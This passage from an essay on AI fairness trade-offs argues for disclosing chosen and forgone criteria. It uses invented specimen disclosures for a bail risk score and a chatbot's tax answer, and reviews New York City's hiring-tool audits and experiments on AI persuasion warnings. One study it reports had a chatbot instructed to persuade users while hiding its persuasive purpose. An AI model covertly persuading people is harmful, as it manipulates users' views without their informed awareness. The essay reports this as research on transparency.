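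Voting on the voting rule would not help, because that vote would need its own rule, and Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings has every property people might want. Negotiation has the same problem. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) lets several parties assign weights to eight fairness metrics and to accuracy, and then look for a compromise. This usefully makes the disagreement explicit, but somebody still has to choose the metrics and decide who takes part.

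The reply shows that no procedure is neutral between all values, but some procedures are still better than others. A bank that let only its shareholders choose the fairness criterion would be using a worse procedure than one that also consulted applicants, and people who disagree about the right criterion could agree about that. The regress can stop at a procedure that the people bound by the result accept, and a developer can ask them whether they do. If one side rejects the procedure, the developer cannot use it to claim that side's consent.

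However, acceptance is a limited test. A large majority might accept a vote on bail rules that it was sure to win, then choose a rule under which most of the harmless people in jail belonged to a minority group. So even a procedure that most people accept needs legal limits on what it can decide.

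## Disclosing the choices

Defendants, job applicants and users can object to a trade-off only if they know someone made one. Chris Pahl, chief privacy officer for Santa Clara County, California, wrote in an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that developers should choose what matters most in each setting, justify the choice, test the result and disclose all of it. He also thinks no generative model can be neutral. A developer who disagrees has just as much reason to take his advice, since nobody can check a claim of neutrality without knowing what kind of neutrality the developer means.

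### What a disclosure should contain

An adequate disclosure gives:

- the system's aim, including exactly what it predicts or what its answers are for
- the criterion the designer chose
- the criteria the designer gave up, and how far the system falls short of each
- the base rates and the threshold
- who decided
- how someone can contest a result or get the choice changed

Companies have the most to gain from leaving out the third item. A vendor could supply every document on the federal memo's list, and satisfy the FTC by admitting that it has other objectives, without disclosing what is lost by pursuing them.

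The first specimen is for the two-group risk score, in the version with equal predictive values. The county is invented.

> Among defendants who are not arrested again, this score flags 20% in group A and 5% in group B. We accepted that gap so that a flag would be equally reliable in both groups. The score estimates the chance that a defendant will be arrested for a new crime within two years of release. It predicts arrests, which are not the same as crimes. The court detains defendants who score 50% or more. By using that threshold, the court treats detaining someone who would not have been arrested again as being as bad as releasing someone who would. We tested the score on 1,000 people from each group, all released before the court began using it. Half of group A and a fifth of group B were arrested again. In each group, 80% of the people flagged were arrested again, and the score missed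 20% of the people who were arrested again. We could have made the false positive rates equal by wrongly flagging another 120 people in group B, but then only half of the flags in that group would have been right. We also accepted unequal detention rates of 50% for group A and 20% for group B. The county's judges chose the criterion and the threshold in March 2026 after a public hearing. The company that built the score advised them but had no vote. Defendants can see the records behind their score, correct mistakes and ask a judge to set the score aside. The judges review both choices every March, and anyone may propose a change.

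A reader can check these figures against each other with Chouldechova's equation. If the county had published only the predictive values and false negative rates, which are equal across the groups, the score would have looked fair, and nobody could have calculated the gap in false positive rates without the base rates.

The nearest thing an assistant has to base rates is how opinion divides, and the nearest thing it has to a risk threshold is how much support a view needs before an answer includes it. The second example is about taxing the wealthy and takes its approval figures from the invented survey of four possible answers.

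> If you ask whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, this assistant sets out the main arguments without giving a verdict. The answer is meant to help you decide, whichever side you start on. It states as fact what the wealthy pay now, and gives the range of economists' estimates where they disagree, as they do about the effect on investment. It includes any position held by at least 10% of American adults, so it leaves out some views, such as that all taxation is theft, unless you ask about them. In our survey, 75% of people who support higher taxes and 62% of people who oppose them said the answer represented their view fairly. A shorter answer won 60% approval from each side, but we chose the longer one because both sides liked it better, even though their approval was less equal. Our staff chose this default in May 2026, and no outside body approved it. You can ask for the best case for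 either side, and businesses that build products on this model can change the default. If you think an answer is unfair, you can report it with the button below. Twice a year we publish the number of complaints from each side and the changes we made.

Many people would dispute the 10% rule, which selects the main arguments by popularity. But disclosing the rule lets someone whose view falls below 10% see why the assistant leaves it out and argue for a different threshold.

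### What existing documents tell a reader

Developers already publish documents that could include this information. A model card describes a model's uses, tests and limits in a standard format, and a system card is a longer report that a laboratory releases with a new model.

| Document | What a reader learns | What a reader often can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model or system card | Test scores for a particular version | Which criteria the developer gave up, and which topics and sides the failures affect |
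| Behaviour specification | The rules the developer wants the assistant to follow | How often the assistant follows them |
| Published system prompt | The exact standing instructions | What training did, and what other businesses tell the same model |
| Bias audit | Measured gaps between groups | Any gap the auditor did not have to measure |
| Label on a single answer | That this answer may be slanted | How the assistant answers other people |

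Some of these documents supply information that others leave out. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the rule for moral questions but not how often the model follows it, whereas Anthropic's system card gives a rate of even-handedness, but only as an average. A reader who had both kinds of document for the same assistant could compare its intended behavior with its measured behavior.

A published system prompt is most useful when an assistant does something odd, as the America.gov chatbot did. It is weaker evidence of how a model normally behaves, because an instruction to be neutral may have little effect, as in the tests of self-preference.

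People see a label while they are reading the answer, but someone has to write the label. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a model could analyse its own answers for bias, but warn that this might amplify the bias. When they wrote, they knew of no classifier built specifically to detect political bias.

Vendors also leave a lot out when they fill in the forms themselves. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a 23-question form that American state and local governments give to companies selling them AI. Of 39 completed forms, 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for. In interviews, several said they saw the form as a chance to stand out from competitors,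 which is understandable because the governments publish the forms in a searchable list.

The forms still gave officials a basis for questions. If a vendor writes that it handles bias through mandatory human review, an agency can ask who does the reviewing and what they check. A bank or city awarding a contract can insist on an answer, but a job applicant can't.

### New York City's published audits

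In July 2023, New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such a tool must get an independent audit every year, publish a summary on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates the ratio used in the four-fifths guideline for each racial and gender group, but the law sets no minimum for this ratio.

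A few months later, *Null Compliance* (2024) measured how many employers had published anything. For the study, 155 students searched for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

These counts do not prove that the other employers broke the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges this for itself, so two employers could use the same tool and only one would have to publish an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders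 cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below four fifths, but the published audits probably show better ratios than the ones employers withheld. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a bad ratio has a reason to do this, because the fine is at most $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation, while a discrimination case could cost much more.

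In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later analysed all 116 audits they could find. Of these, 53% had at least one ratio below four fifths. This is compatible with the earlier figure, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

Missing data made many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants have not stated their sex. If all 50 are women, the tool may have selected between 40 and 90 of 150 women, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants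 were divided between groups in the same proportions as the others, the figure was 28%.

Some audits were uninformative for other reasons. In one, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so a company's audit might include none of its own applicants. For tools that score people, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 100 people apply from each of two groups and 50 from each score above the median, the ratio of those shares is a perfect 1, but the ten highest scorers could all come from one group. An employer who interviews only those ten would reject everyone in the other group.

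Even a flawless audit under this law would omit most of what the county's specimen discloses. It would contain no error rates or predictive values, so readers could not see what the employer had given up. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75%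 of them never reached the department.

Six months before the review, the department's commissioner told the city council that the department had received few complaints. That was weak evidence that employers were complying, given what happened to the test calls. She also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Enforcement may now become stricter. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new commissioner whose early priorities include algorithmic decisions.

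Connecticut has chosen notices instead of audits. From October 2027, employers there must tell people that they use an automated tool, what it is for, and what personal data it analyses, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Legislators dropped an earlier requirement to give the main reasons for a decision against someone. An applicant will therefore learn that the employer used a tool, but not how the tool treats different groups or why it counted against her.

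### Whether warnings reduce influence

Telling people they are talking to an AI does little to protect them from persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for a policy using facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Without any disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent "AI-generated" label, it rose by 13.1 points. When people saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, it rose by only 6.3 points.

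The label probably made no difference because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required providers to make sure people know this, but on this evidence, knowing it will not make them harder to persuade. The instructions did give people new information, but they revealed the chatbot's position, its method and the fact that it had been told to hide its purpose together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. About half of the chatbot's influence remained even when people were shown the instructions.

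Warnings about bias have had mixed results. In the two experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an assistant suggested slanted ways to continue their sentences, and their views moved towards the assistant's. The researchers tried warning people before or after they wrote, but one of them, Naaman, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

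People may also know about a distortion and accept it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found that AI help changed how writers came across to readers, including by making them seem more opinionated. The writers objected to many of these changes but, even when they knew about them, still preferred the AI-assisted text.

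Warning people that an AI favours one political side can make them less open to its corrections of mistaken beliefs. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change their minds. Some participants first read that its training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a picture of its maker's chief executive with a politician from that party. This warning reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of people who gave up the belief completely was 34% without the warning and 22% with it.

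Democrats and Republicans read opposite warnings about the same model, and the warnings' effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. A warning of bias can evidently work whether or not it is true, and it can make people resist accurate information. A developer who discloses a slant should therefore state which topics it affects, its direction and its size. That would at least help users decide which answers to discount, although none of these experiments tested such a specific disclosure.

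### Objections to relying on disclosure

Few people read notices, and in New York the notices were hard to find. The students in *Null Compliance* clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often gave up without finding one. But a disclosure can help people who never see it if a journalist or lawyer reads it. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the flaws in the audits only because employers had published them, though finding the audits took hundreds of hours. Some employers had also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers recommend a central public archive, a standard format and a duty to keep old versions available. The important facts should also appear when a system's users need them, as the chatbot's instructions did in the British experiment.

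A public choice can also be unjust. A court that jails harmless people in group A at four times the rate for group B does not treat them more fairly by announcing it. They can use the figure in a lawsuit or an election campaign, but the announcement should not give the court a defence. Connecticut's law sensibly bars employers from citing their use of an automated tool as a defence to a discrimination claim, but lets courts consider whether they tested the tool for bias.

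Another worry is that full disclosure would help people cheat. If applicants learn that a hiring tool gives extra points for the word "leadership", they will add it to their résumés. The specimens avoid this problem because they don't reveal how a system weighs each fact. A defendant can't lower his score just by knowing that the threshold is 50%. An auditor can inspect the weights in confidence. For assistants, an outside tester can publish its method but keep some questions secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass.

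Companies can cheat too. Gerchick and colleagues warn that an auditor might pick the data that make a tool look least biased. The remedy is more disclosure, including the dates the data cover and how many people the auditor left out.

A long report can hide its most important figure. *Null Compliance* concludes that none of the audits it examined, which were mostly tables of rates and ratios, explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. A vendor could publish forty fairness measures and put the gap in false positive rates on the last page. Someone other than the vendor should decide before the tests which kind of error does the most harm, because the vendor gains the most from putting an unflattering figure last. The report should then open with the gap in that error's rate, as the county's does.
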